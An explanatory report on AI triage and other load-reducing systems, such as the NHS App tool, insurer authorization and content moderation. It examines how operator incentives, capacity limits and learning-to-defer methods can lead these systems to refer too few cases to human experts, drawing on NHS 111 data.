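# AI systems meant to reduce the load on scarce experts, and the risk that they refer too few cases

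## What these systems do and what counts as under-referral

Health services, insurers and online platforms receive more cases than their experts have time to look at. Many now use AI to sort the cases, so that a nurse, doctor or human reviewer sees some and software settles the rest. A load-reducing deployment is a system commissioned so that fewer cases reach a scarce human expert, and a referral is the passing of a case to that expert. The owners of these systems want fewer referrals. A system can achieve that by getting better at recognising cases that don't need an expert, but the worry is that it may instead hold back some that do.

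### The triage tool in the NHS App

England's National Health Service is adding an AI triage tool to the NHS App, which three in four people in the country already have. According to NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every app user by April 2028. Triage means sorting patients by the urgency and nature of their need. A patient enters a problem, and the tool asks questions, choosing later ones based on earlier answers. It may then direct the patient to a GP (family doctor) appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice. Otherwise, it gives clinicians the information they need to decide which patients come first.

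Public accounts differ on whether a clinician looks at every request. NHS England's "either/or" wording above would allow the tool to send some patients elsewhere with no clinician involved. But in the pilot, as described in HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool wrote a summary, a clinician reviewed it, and the practice then contacted the patient by phone or text. Clow and Hope, in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, also promise that the triage "will include clinical review".

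If a clinician reads every summary, the tool reorders the clinician's work, and its typical serious mistake is placing a sick patient too low in the pile. But if some patients go straight to self-care advice, the serious mistake is a sick patient whom no clinician ever hears about. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, a research protocol by Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), reports that humans still review the final decisions of AI triage in the NHS, though policymakers and developers discuss fully automated versions. University of Oxford researchers are running an 18-month trial of AI triage at the practice that hosted the NHS App pilot, and their industry partner already speaks of "safely automating some clinical pathways" in the longer term.

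Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, said at a conference in March 2026 that the tool is needed because demand on general practice will not go away and "the money isn't there" to meet it in the old ways, as Pulse reported in *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Clow and Hope say the tool benefits the health service by helping "to safely divert and reduce avoidable demand", and they put the share of GP and emergency patients whom other services could treat effectively at 40%.

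The pilot took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. NHS England reported that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether requests had simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. The 29% drop could mean that the tool settled many requests or that patients made the same requests through the app, and neither would show whether the tool missed sick patients. Steady satisfaction is weak evidence that it didn't, since a patient whom the tool wrongly reassures may be satisfied for a while.

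In *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026), published in August, NHS England places AI triage among the projects whose benefits it is less confident of, because "the evidence base is weaker". It values getting a patient to the right place first time by multiplying the activity avoided by the difference in cost between the actual and the optimal care pathway. A GP appointment that never happens therefore counts as a gain, but this is correct only if the patient didn't need the appointment, which somebody has to check separately.

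### What happens to the cases no expert sees

The NHS tool has the same parts as systems outside medicine: a stream of cases, something that sorts them, an expert with limited time, and a default outcome for every case the expert never sees. The default outcome gets less attention than the sorting, although it determines who is harmed by a mistake.

Screening cases to reduce the load on experts predates AI. *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians* (Haimi and Wheeler, 2024) traces telephone triage to American health maintenance organizations (insurers that also provide or arrange care), which found that they could save money by reserving in-person appointments for the sickest patients. In that setting, the default outcome is advice to stay at home or wait. When the nurse or the software fails to refer a patient with a serious illness, the patient bears the harm, and often doesn't know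 that anything went wrong until the illness gets worse.

In insurance, failing to refer a case can harm either the insurer or the patient, depending on whether the software approves or refuses requests by itself. Many insurers require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Suppose an insurer's software approves routine requests for knee scans by itself and sends doubtful ones to a doctor. If it fails to refer a doubtful request, the insurer pays for a scan that the patient probably didn't need. The insurer bears most of that loss, so it has a strong reason to look for similar errors. If the software instead refused requests by itself, and sorted them just as accurately, the loss would fall on a patient who goes without a scan that a doctor would have approved.

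If an online platform leaves posts up by default, a threat that the software scores as harmless stays online, and the missed referral harms the person it was aimed at. If the default is removal, the software may take down a news report that quotes the threat, which harms the journalist.

A claim that a system "refers too few cases" is incomplete without the default outcome, meaning what happens to a case that isn't referred. The people who commissioned the system will tend to correct under-referral if it harms them, but they have much less incentive to do so if it harms a patient or a stranger.

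### Counting missed cases

Under-referral means failing to refer a case that needed the expert, and over-referral means referring one that didn't. In health triage, the usual terms are under-triage and over-triage, and they cover the level of care as well as yes-or-no decisions. Haimi and Wheeler count sending a patient to a lower level of care than is safe or timely as under-referral, even if the patient gets some care.

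An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A service receives 10,000 contacts, 200 of which need the expert. The expert used to look at all 10,000. The service then installs a system that refers 2,000 contacts, including 160 of the 200 that need the expert.

| | Needed the expert | Did not need the expert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referred | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |
| Not referred | 40 | 7,960 | 8,000 |
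| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The expert's load has fallen by 80%. The negative predictive value, which is the share of non-referred cases that did not need the expert, is 7,960 out of 8,000, or 99.5%. Both numbers would look excellent in a board paper. But sensitivity, the share of cases needing the expert that the system referred, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. One needy case in five went to the default outcome. (Specificity, the share of cases not needing the expert that the system left alone, is 7,960 out of 9,800, or about 81%.)

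A system can be right about 99.5% of the cases it holds back and still miss a fifth of the people who need the expert, because very few people do. If only 2% of cases need the expert, a system that refers no one has a negative predictive value (the share of held-back cases that didn't need referral) of 98%. That is only two percentage points below a perfect system, and any figure in that range sounds reassuring.

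Negative predictive value also varies with the mix of cases, even when the sorting doesn't change. If we take Clow and Hope's figure at face value, so that 60% of patients need a GP or an emergency department, and keep the table's sensitivity and specificity, negative predictive value drops to about 73%. Conversely, an app that attracts thousands of extra trivial requests will raise it without finding any more sick patients.

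The measured rate of under-referral can depend heavily on the denominator, as data from Swedish hospitals show. These hospitals decide from ambulance reports whether to call out a full trauma team, a limited one or none. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) covers five of them before and after a change in the criteria. Under the old criteria, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. They made up 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who didn't get it, but 53.8% of all 93 severely injured patients. Most of the 1,037 did get a limited team.

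After the change, the two measures moved in opposite directions, though neither shift was statistically significant. The hospitals called out far fewer limited teams for people with minor injuries, which shrank the first measure's denominator, and under-triage on that measure rose to 7.1%. Among the severely injured, under-triage fell slightly, to 49.4%. A manager watching only one measure would have concluded that safety was getting worse or, if anything, slightly better, depending on which measure it was.

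Trauma researchers know about this problem but haven't settled on one convention. *Calculating trauma triage precision* defines the under-triage rate as one minus sensitivity, which gives 20% for the table above. *Assessing the appropriateness of helicopter emergency medical services for non-traumatic emergencies*, a study from rural Japan, divides the missed patients by everyone who travelled by ground ambulance alone. The same method gives 0.5% for the table. The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping under-triage below 5%, so the invented system fails badly by the first method and passes easily by the second. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* reports critics' objection that the second method understates under-triage where most injuries are minor. Most load-reducing deployments also handle mostly minor cases, so sensitivity is the first figure to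 ask for when judging whether a system refers too few.

Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it depends on how someone defines "needed the expert". Another Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, defined severe injury by a score that doctors work out afterwards, and found 47 under-triaged patients, 28.8% of the severely injured. Only about five of the 47 needed an emergency intervention, while 21 of the 102 patients whom the score classed as over-triaged did need one. A stricter or looser definition of need would have changed which patients counted as missed. All of these calculations also assume that somebody knows about the 40 in the bottom row of the table. In practice, this takes a non-referral audit, in which experts review a random sample of the cases that the system did not refer.

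### Mistakes, rationing and bias

A system could miss the same 40 cases for quite different reasons, so the misses alone don't show that anything is wrong with its goal.

Some missed referrals will be ordinary mistakes. For example, a patient might write that she has a headache but not mention that it came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. A careful doctor reading the same message might also have misjudged her case. Any system working from little information will refer some cases unnecessarily and miss others that need referral. The remedy is better questions or better information.

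Others may result from rationing. Suppose the system ranks contacts by estimated need, and the 500 just below the cut-off include 10 of the 40. Referring them would use 500 of the expert's slots to find 10 people. If the expert has no slots left, or if those slots would do more good elsewhere, a service can reasonably decide not to refer the 500. A slot's capacity cost is the value of its best other use, and it rises as experts get scarcer. Over-referral, which Haimi and Wheeler class as likely safe but not cost-effective, can therefore do harm when capacity is fixed, because an unnecessary appointment may take a slot that a sicker patient needed.

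The King's Fund, a health think tank, lists six forms of rationing in the NHS, including delay, denial, deterrence and deflection, which means sending people to another service. An app that points patients to a pharmacy could be deflecting them or giving good advice, depending on the patient. Maybin and Klein, in *Thinking about rationing*, stress that a service should be clear about which strategies it is using, and that is a reasonable test for an AI system too. A patient who is told "you might benefit from a GP, but there isn't one free", rather than "you don't need a GP", knows to come back if things get worse or to try elsewhere.

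Under-referral bias is a systematic tendency to refer too few cases, given the harm done by each of the two errors and the true shortage of experts. In the example, not referring the 500 would be bias if the expert had empty slots, or if finding those 10 people was plainly worth the 500 appointments. The bias can come from the referral threshold, which is the estimated probability of need above which the system refers a case. It can also come from the estimates, if the system rates patients as less ill than their answers warrant. In that case, the threshold itself may look sensible.

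A system can have this bias even if it makes many over-referrals. The table has 1,840 over-referrals and 40 missed cases, or 46 wasted appointments per missed case. If one missed case does more harm than a hundred wasted appointments, 46 may be too few. Shaw and colleagues note that when information is limited, NHS 111, the national telephone and online triage service, may take the precaution of sending patients to a higher level of care than they need.

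Rationing can also turn into bias without any change to the software. A practice that is two doctors short sets a high threshold and tells its patients so. If the practice hires two doctors a year later but leaves the threshold where it was, patients just below the threshold will still get self-care advice, even though the shortage that justified that advice is over.

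## Choosing when to refer, and what pulls the choice off course

We can tell whether a system's referral threshold is too high by calculating where it should be. Suppose the system estimates that a patient has a probability p of needing the expert. Referring a patient who does need the expert avoids a loss L, the monetary value of the harm the expert can prevent. Every referral costs c, mostly for the expert's time. Referral does more good than harm on average when pL exceeds c, so the threshold should be c/L.

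If a referral costs £40 and a missed case does £4,000 of preventable harm, the threshold for referral is a 1% chance that the patient needs an expert. A service that follows this rule will refer some patients even though 99 in 100 like them don't need one.

Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold model for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* explains how they derived the threshold, which is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care.

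The £40 is the full cost of a referral only if the expert has time to spare. Suppose the slot would otherwise go to another patient, who would gain £120 from it. The appointment costs £40 whoever gets it, so displacing that patient loses a further £80 (£120 − £40). This is the capacity cost, k, and it raises the threshold to (c + k)/L, which here is £120/£4,000, or 3%. Scarcity alone can therefore justify fewer referrals. A patient with a 2% chance of needing the expert should be referred when experts have time to spare, but not when they are this scarce.

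England's bowel cancer screening programme makes this kind of trade-off openly. It refers people for further tests, usually a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel), if the concentration of blood in their stool sample exceeds a set cut-off. In *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening*, Li, Sharples and colleagues (2020) used a pilot with 27,238 participants to estimate the effect of different cut-offs. A cut-off of 20 micrograms per gram would catch 82.2% of cancers and refer 7.8% of participants. A cut-off of 120, which England adopted in 2019, would catch 47.8% of cancers and refer 2.1% of participants.

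By the same estimates, bowel cancer affects about 1.4% of people with readings from 20 to 39 and 3.5% of those with readings from 80 to 119. A cut-off of 120 leaves out both groups. Colonoscopy also finds growths that could become cancer, so these percentages understate the benefit of referring these people. According to *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, the UK National Screening Committee chose 120 based on cost-effectiveness and system capacity. Cancer Research UK reports that the committee considers 20 the optimal cut-off but recommends moving towards it over time, taking capacity into account.

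### The operator's own threshold

The formula includes every cost, whoever bears it, but an operator protecting its own finances would include only the costs it bears itself. Suppose a company earns £60 for each referral it avoids and bears half the loss from each missed case. Each referral then costs it £40 plus the £60 it doesn't earn, and each missed case costs it £2,000. Without the capacity cost, its threshold is (40 + 60)/2,000, or 5%. Patients with a 1% to 5% chance of needing the expert should get a referral, but the company does better financially by not referring them.

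The table varies the same invented figures.

| Operator's position | Cost to it of a referral | Cost to it of a missed case | Its threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bears all costs, experts plentiful | £40 | £4,000 | 1% |
| Bears all costs, experts scarce | £120 | £4,000 | 3% |
| Earns £60 per avoided referral | £100 | £4,000 | 2.5% |
| Bears half the loss | £40 | £2,000 | 2% |
| Earns £60 and bears half the loss | £100 | £2,000 | 5% |
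| Pays damages of three times the loss | £40 | £12,000 | 0.3% |
| Pays nothing for the expert | £0 | £4,000 | 0% |

The payment multiplies the threshold by 2.5 and the halved loss doubles it, so together they raise it fivefold. If the company also allowed for an £80 capacity cost, its threshold would be 9%. An operator that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to refer anyone.

A threshold of 5% doesn't prove that the operator has a bad incentive, though, because a service that bears every cost and has a capacity cost of £160 would choose the same threshold. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out what the experts would otherwise do with their time.

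The number of patients affected by a small error in the threshold also depends on how many have risks between the right threshold and the actual one. In England, doctors use a 3% risk of cancer as the guide for urgent referral. *Incidence of ‘Low-Risk but Not No-Risk’ Features of Cancer* reports that lowering it to 2% would make 8% more patients eligible, while lowering it to 1% would make 136% more eligible.

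### Pressures to refer too few

A target based only on load sets the threshold by quota instead of by calculation. If a hospital has to turn back 25% of referrals, its threshold is whatever level of risk separates the bottom quarter from the rest, regardless of c, k and L. That quarter may contain only trivial cases if local GPs refer freely, but it may contain people who plainly need a specialist if GPs refer only patients who worry them. An insurer's target for how many requests reach a physician has the same flaw.

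The NHS came close to such a quota in 2026. A national framework had mentioned a "diversion rate" of at least 25% for GP referrals, and GPs objected. *Specialist advice and elective single point of access*, a letter from NHS England to practices and hospitals, then said that there was no national target and that the clinical threshold for referral had not changed. It described the 25% as an estimate of the share of patients a consultant could help without a hospital appointment. The Royal College of GPs welcomed the letter and warned that a rigid target could have created barriers to timely care (RCGP, 2026).

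Softer targets remain. Since April 2025, GPs have received £20 for asking a specialist's advice before referring, and NHS England hoped this would help divert two million requests from hospital care in the first year. Pulse's *GP A&G requests set to fall short of budget allocated for scheme* reports about 1.1 million diversions by the end of December. According to Pulse's *GP advice and guidance requests up nearly a quarter since payment introduced*, the official data count a request as diverted when the specialist returns it with advice expected to avoid a referral. The count therefore rises even if the patient later turns out to have needed the appointment. Pulse has reported that specialists in Hampshire used the advice process to downgrade GPs' cancer referrals. Some of those downgrades may have been right, but a count of diversions can't show which ones were.

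Even a system with no target can drift towards under-referral, because nobody sees its misses. Suppose that 5% of callers with a certain mild-sounding complaint need a doctor, and the right threshold for referral is 3%. If the system refers the first ten such callers, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will need a doctor. If it then sets its risk estimate at 0%, it stops referring these callers and gets no further results that could correct the estimate. If two of the ten had needed a doctor, the system would have overestimated the risk at 20%, but it would have kept referring, and further results would have brought the estimate down towards 5%.

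Errors towards confidence therefore tend to last longer than errors towards caution, which tend to correct themselves. This can happen without anyone intending it or profiting from it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe the same problem in AI systems that learn from expert feedback: if an estimate becomes too optimistic too early, the system stops getting the feedback that would correct it.

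Some missed cases come to light on their own, but late. In a bowel screening programme with a cut-off of 80, *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* found that almost half of the patients diagnosed with bowel cancer within two years of screening had tested negative. Doctors found those cancers a median of 13 months after the test, once symptoms had developed. A developer who looked only at the first six months after the test would have missed most of them.

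An AI system can learn the effects of an old shortage from its training data. Developers need examples of cases that did and didn't need an expert, and the easiest examples to get are past decisions, which reflect how many experts were free as well as how ill the patients were. *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care* separates the two, using 12,380 bedside assessments of patients who were deteriorating on hospital wards. Patients referred when the critical care unit was full were, on average, as ill as those referred when it had at least two free beds. The assessors recommended critical care for 35.8% of the first group and 37.2% of the second, a difference that could easily be chance, but the units admitted 25.0% of the first group and 37.6% of the second.

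Software trained to predict admission from these records would classify some patients who weren't admitted because beds were short as not needing admission. Training it on the recommendations instead would avoid this. The distortion would be small here, because 81% of the assessments took place when at least two beds were free. It could be much larger in a service that has been short of staff for years, which would also have no quiet periods for comparison.

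Developers could train on what happened to patients instead, but they often don't know what happened to the ones whom nobody referred. The same problem arises in child protection, where a hotline learns how a case turned out only if a worker decides to look into it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this problem by hiding the outcomes of screened-out cases. The methods that used outcomes became less accurate, while a model trained only on human decisions was unaffected. Every case has a decision, which makes past decisions tempting as training data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that some kinds of case never appear in the outcome data because people always screen them out, so a model can only extrapolate to them.

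Paying for savings raises the threshold for referral more directly, as in the £60 example. From 1991 to 1999, English general practices could choose to hold a budget for certain planned operations and keep whatever they didn't spend. *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (2006) compared these practices with others before and after the government abolished the scheme. Afterwards, admissions for the operations the budgets had covered rose by 3.5% to 5.1%, and by around 8% among the practices that had joined earliest. *The impact of Croatia's 2013 Primary Care Payment Reform* likewise found that a rural practice made fewer hospital referrals after a reform that rewarded making fewer, though one practice is weak evidence. Medicare contractors who earn a share of the spending they prevent have a similar incentive.

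In the fundholding study, money changed referrals by a few per cent among doctors, who also have professional duties to their patients. The study doesn't establish that the patients who went without operations needed them.

Judging referrals by how many prove "necessary" is a subtler pressure. A service can nearly always improve that figure by raising its threshold, because the cases it drops are the ones least likely to need the expert. The figure is also an average over everyone referred, so it doesn't show the risk of a patient who only just meets the threshold. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give the example of CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. Among women at or above the current cut-off, 9% have the disease, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of only 1%. A health service that aims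 to refer at 3% would think this cut-off strict if it looked only at the average, even though the cut-off lets through women whose risk is below 3%. Elsewhere the same average could hide a cut-off that is too high.

The best evidence against this measure comes from Møller, Gildea and colleagues (2015), in *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality*, who followed 215,284 cancer patients from 8,049 general practices. How long patients lived was associated with the number of urgent referrals their practice made and the share of its cancers that were found through urgent referral, but not with the share of its urgent referrals that proved to be cancer. Patients at practices that made little use of urgent referral had a 7% higher hazard of death (the risk of dying at any given time) than patients at practices with intermediate use. If that difference was causal,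 about 2,400 more of them might have been alive after four years. It may not have been causal, because the practices could have differed in other ways, and an earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same day.

Finally, a service may keep a threshold that it set during a shortage, like the practice that hired two doctors but went on giving self-care advice. In the running example, the threshold should fall from 3% back to 1%. Judging by the admission figures above, intensive care doctors seem to adjust this way bed by bed, although *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage*, from New York State, didn't find the usual pattern of fewer and sicker admissions when beds were short. A software threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise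 the fixed thresholds that online platforms typically use, because the review queue overflows when many borderline posts arrive, and when few do, the software doesn't send reviewers other posts in which they could be catching errors.

Bowel screening shows how long a strict threshold can last. The UK National Screening Committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, but England is only now lowering its cut-off from 120 to 80, with completion due by March 2028. *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (UK National Screening Committee, 2026) cites University of Sheffield modelling which predicts that the change will produce 36% more positive results and find 663 more bowel cancers a year in the short term, and prevent 867 deaths a year after 25 years. The programme needs time to recruit staff for the extra tests, so at least part of the delay reflects a real shortage, and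 this isn't a clear case of a threshold being kept after the reason for it has gone.

### Pressures to refer too many

Liability pushes the other way, towards more referrals. A patient whom the system wrongly reassures may sue, but one who has an unnecessary appointment almost certainly won't. If the operator expects to pay three times the actual loss for each missed case, its threshold falls to 0.3%, and it will refer many patients whom a neutral service would not. The effect depends on someone noticing the miss and tracing it to the system. A heart attack on the evening a patient follows advice to rest is easy to trace, but a cancer found 13 months later may not be, so liability probably lowers the threshold much more for sudden illnesses than for slow ones.

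Cautious protocols can have the same effect without the threat of a lawsuit. A protocol asks a fixed set of questions and treats everyone who gives the same answers alike. Suppose most callers who report a certain kind of chest pain have strained a muscle, but a few are having a heart attack. If the questions can't distinguish them, the protocol has to refer all of them or none. Referring them all is correct if the group's average risk is above the threshold. But protocol writers may go further and design the protocol to refer every group in which a serious illness is possible at all. NHS 111's precautionary referrals could reflect either approach.

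Anyone who refers a case without supplying the expert also bears little of the expense. English practices outside the budget scheme paid nothing towards their patients' hospital admissions, so they had no financial reason to limit referrals. The rise in admissions after the scheme ended could therefore mean that patients were getting operations they had needed all along, or that doctors had gone back to referring too freely.

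A care unit manager in Sweden, interviewed for *Information and support to patients*, described how billing affects a hospital's referrals. Some young, healthy emergency patients need a gastroscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) that doesn't have to take place in the hospital. If the emergency unit refers them to another clinic, the unit gets the invoice, so it tells them to ask their GP for the test instead. This costs the unit nothing but gives an overloaded GP an unnecessary referral. Similarly, if the developer of an AI symptom checker employs no doctors, sending someone to an emergency department costs it nothing, unless its contract rewards it for keeping people away.

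If the pressures to refer too few cases are stronger, experts who review cases just below the threshold should find that more than (c + k)/L of them needed referral. Referrals should fall when operators start to profit from savings, and stay low after more experts become available. Misses should be most common in conditions that take a long time to become apparent. If the opposing pressures are stronger, fewer than (c + k)/L of the cases just above the threshold will have needed the expert. The experts' workload should barely fall after the system is introduced, and any new appointments should fill up with trivial cases.

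The same system could refer too many cases of one kind and too few of another. A triage app might send every caller with chest pain to hospital while telling too many people with months of tiredness to rest. Its overall referral rate could then look about right.

### Learning to defer

A developer can train a model to decide which cases to answer and which to pass to a person, instead of setting a threshold by hand. This method, called "learning to defer", grew out of older work, going back to Chow around 1970, on models that decline to answer when they aren't confident enough. Those models assign the same fixed penalty to every refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that the person who takes over also makes mistakes, and more on some cases than on others. If a model is unsure about an unusual type of melanoma, for instance, but the doctor is even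 worse at recognising it, the model should answer anyway.

Their objective, in slightly simplified notation, is to minimise the sum over all cases of

(1 − s) × M + s × (H + γ)

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it answers. M is the loss from the model's answer, H is the loss from the person's decision, and γ is a fixed cost of deferring. The sum is smallest if the model defers whenever it expects M to be greater than H + γ. For a case that would otherwise go without referral, M is pL. If the expert makes no mistakes, H is zero, and with γ equal to c this is the same c/L threshold as before.

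Training a model on this objective directly is hard because deferrals and errors are all-or-nothing, while training works by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and constructed a smooth substitute for the objective. They proved that the substitute has the same best solution when the aim is to minimise errors. They also showed that training the model first and adding a deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake, because a simple model trained on all cases may do poorly on all of them when it could have specialised in those the expert finds hard.

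With a capacity limit, the model minimises the same sum but defers at most B cases. The standard technique adds a price, λ, to each deferral and raises it until the number of deferrals fits the limit. The model then defers when M is greater than H + γ + λ, so λ serves as the capacity cost k. A manager who sets B has therefore chosen a value for k, perhaps without realising it. If the limit pushes λ up to £200 in the running example, the threshold is £240/£4,000, or 6%. That may be right if the experts are overwhelmed, but if they have free slots, the true capacity cost is close to zero and the limit is causing under-referral. It would be worth asking developers to report λ so that others can check the assumption.

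Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, set a lower limit on the human workload as well as an upper one. During training, one penalty rises if the model defers too much and another rises if it defers too little. A minimum workload guarantees some referrals, but it doesn't guarantee that they include enough of the cases needing the expert, as a minimum sensitivity would. They also drop the assumption that people are equally accurate all day. In their simulations, a person warms up, peaks and then tires as cases accumulate, so a referral late in a heavy session prevents less harm. This is a reasonable argument for referring less, because a system that swamps its experts with easy cases can make them worse at the hard ones. Their method beat earlier ones on image-classification tasks, though the tests used simulated expert fatigue.

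Most of this work assumes that the developer has a complete set of labelled cases before the system goes live. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that recent methods that add workload limits, including some from 2025, are still largely trained this way. But a deployed system learns the correct answer only for the cases it refers.

Saketos and colleagues tackle that problem together with the queue. In their October 2026 paper, a language model drafts an answer to each query and gives a confidence level, and the system decides whether to send the answer or refer the query to an expert. It refers the query if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the expert plus the expected cost of the extra congestion. The threshold for referral automatically rises as the queue grows and falls as it clears. To avoid becoming confident too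 early, the algorithm assumes that the model's answers are as unreliable as the evidence so far plausibly allows, so it refers more at the start and less as expert reviews come in.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm for content moderation weighs the avoidable loss against delay in a similar way. It also sends some posts to reviewers mainly to learn from their verdicts, and keeps at most one such post in the queue at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

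In a test on medical exam questions, the method of Saketos and colleagues outperformed one that ignored the queue, when experts were busy. But their method assumes that experts are always right, and it allows no referrals when the queue is full, however high the risk. It also takes the costs as given. They measure performance by regret, which is the extra cost compared with a policy that uses the same costs but knows the AI model's accuracy from the start. If an operator enters £2,000 for a missed case because it pays only half the cost of one, the algorithm will learn a threshold twice as high as it should be, and its regret will still be low.

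## What telephone triage shows

Telephone triage is good for studying which of these pressures is stronger, because researchers can link the calls to hospital records and see what happened to the callers.

### How NHS 111 sorts a call

NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls from April 2025 to March 2026, or about 54,500 a day, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). A call handler without clinical training first asks questions from a program called NHS Pathways, which uses the answers to recommend a service and a time limit, such as contacting a GP within six hours. Some calls end after this step, with an ambulance sent or advice to visit a pharmacy or stay at home. In the rest, a clinician, usually a nurse, reassesses the symptoms and makes a new decision. Clinicians assessed 45% of triaged calls that year. Of the final recommendations, 12% were for an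 ambulance, 7% for an emergency department, 43% for primary care and 9%, or 1.5 million, for self-care.

In two-step triage, the call handler saves nurses and paramedics from taking every call, and the clinician saves GPs, ambulance crews and emergency departments from seeing every patient. Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*, write that the arrangement is "intended to make best use of the clinical workforce". (In Northern Ireland, a clinician typically does the triage from the start.) Two-step triage may move work more than reduce it. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK*, a review, found that telephone triage shifts work from GPs to nurses but doesn't reduce the total time clinicians spend with patients.

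Most researchers who study NHS 111 say that call handlers following a script refer too many people, and that clinicians then move many of them to less urgent care. This suggests that wanting to save experts' time is not enough to cause under-referral, because otherwise both steps should refer too few people. The researchers' account fits the average call in England, but it fits callers who are most ill less well.

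### What clinicians change when they reassess a call

Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, analysed about 200,000 calls that clinicians had triaged for English urgent care providers in 2019 and 2020. They could compare the clinician's decision with the call handler's for 98,946 of these calls. Clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of these calls and raised it for 12%.

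Many of the changes were large. Clinicians downgraded 92% of the 36,424 calls that call handlers had marked as needing care within an hour, and moved 17% to self-care. They upgraded 9% of the calls marked for care within 24 hours to emergencies or to care within two hours. Chest pain and breathlessness had the highest odds of an upgrade, while earache and dizziness had the highest odds of a downgrade.

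A downgrade doesn't prove that the call handler was wrong, since the clinician could be mistaken. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) therefore linked the same 98,946 calls to hospital records for the next 24 hours. About a fifth of the patients went to an emergency department, were admitted to hospital, or both.

| | Call handler | Clinician |
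| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity of "care within 6 hours" for emergency department visits | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity of "care within 6 hours" for hospital admissions | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| Specificity of "care within 1 hour" for emergency department visits | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Share of "care within 2 hours" calls followed by an emergency department visit | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of "care within 2 hours" calls followed by a hospital admission | 9.2% | 18.0% |

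Call handlers missed fewer patients and clinicians raised fewer false alarms. This could happen simply because clinicians rated fewer calls as urgent, but they also seem to have been better at distinguishing more urgent patients from less urgent ones. Handlers marked 36,424 calls for care within an hour, including those of 1,577 of the roughly 3,000 patients whom emergency departments later put in their two most urgent categories. Clinicians marked 45% fewer calls (19,984) for care within two hours, but these included slightly more of those patients (1,655).

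Clinicians also gave 493 of the 3,000 patients in most urgent need a level less urgent than care within six hours, compared with 159 for call handlers. They put 202 of the 493 in the lowest category, which covers self-care and advice to contact a different service. The 493 make up only 0.5% of all the calls but 16.4% of the patients in most urgent need, which is the same problem of denominators as in the Swedish trauma data.

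Not all of the 493 were mistakes. Some patients will have got worse after the call, and emergency departments vary in how they judge urgency. About half of the 493 went home without being admitted to hospital. Among patients admitted after a less urgent triage decision, 63% went home within a day.

Two features of the data also make the steps look more different than they are. The first is that the sample contains only calls that went on to a clinician, which handlers had mostly rated as urgent. It leaves out any call that a handler ended by wrongly telling someone with a serious illness to stay at home, so the handlers' 93.5% is too high. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier research on NHS 111 in which 11% of the people advised to care for themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged 88% of them to have urgent needs, and 37% of them were admitted to hospital.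 That is about 40 admissions for every 1,000 people advised to care for themselves.

The second is that patients act on the clinician's advice. If the nurse sends a patient to hospital, he will probably go, and will then count as a correct referral. If she advises him to stay at home, he may do so even if he is seriously ill, and he won't count as a miss unless he turns up within 24 hours. Patients don't act on the call handler's superseded decision, so its measured accuracy doesn't benefit in this way. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained clinicians with other advisers on calls about children, and found that callers follow the clinicians' advice more reliably. This is good for patients if the advice is right, but it makes attendance a biased measure of the advice's accuracy.

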